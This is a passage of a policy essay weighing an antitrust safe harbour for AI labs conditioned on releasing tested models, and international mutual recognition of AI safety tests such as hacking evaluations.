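The public would get tested American models, and competition among hosts could make them cheap to use. Small developers would have no new duties, and American businesses would have less reason to rely on foreign models that no independent body had approved. An attacker could still choose whichever model was most useful, so the bargain would do more to reduce dependence on China than to prevent misuse.

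A lab that would rather not publish could benefit if its model failed the evaluation, because it would keep the antitrust protection and release nothing. The law would therefore need to require a substitute, such as an older model or one trained without the dangerous material. *Position* (2025), an academic paper, suggests a related rule requiring frontier labs to release small "analog" versions of their models. These would probably be safer to publish, but they would put less pressure on prices.

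The trade also depends on how much the labs need the safe harbour. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an exemption is needed, and one of the two answers it offered them was that none is. If Miller is right, or if Congress passes a narrow bill with no conditions, the labs will have little reason to release their weights.

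The proposal came at a bad time politically. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Manhattan Institute's condition partly answers both criticisms, because the labs would have to supply their competitors with models. It would do less to reassure people who object to any agreement among the largest companies about how fast to develop AI.

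### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition would reduce duplicate testing without requiring governments to agree on which models are too dangerous. Regulators already accept some foreign inspections of medicine factories this way. For AI models, governments would first agree on what a test must measure, including what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. They would then approve testers and accept their results, but each government would still apply its own threshold for danger.

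If five countries each required a hacking test that costs $400,000, a small developer would pay $2 million for separate tests, but only $400,000, plus some paperwork, if all five accepted the same one. Accepting a shared test would remove repeated work, but it wouldn't resolve conflicts between laws, because country A could still forbid a model that country B allowed.

Some of the groundwork for a common rule exists. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and Özcan and colleagues think cooperation between developers and bodies such as AISI and the EU's AI Office could lead to industry standards. Britain, the United States and the EU could start with hacking tests, which reveal less about how to cause mass deaths than biology tests do. China would be harder to include, because each side would have to trust results it could not fully inspect.

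Developers would look for the most lenient approved tester, so each government would need the right to repeat a test and to stop accepting results from a tester that missed obvious dangers. Checking a tester's work is easier with open models than with closed ones because anyone can do it once the weights are released, but by then it is too late to undo a mistaken release.

If large hosts in several countries asked for a recognised test result before offering a model to customers, Cedar, the company in country C, would have a commercial reason to test its model, even though recognition would not force it to. A single test would give it access to all of those markets. This would not persuade a developer that wants no customers, but Moonshot, which earns money from large hosts, might well agree to test.
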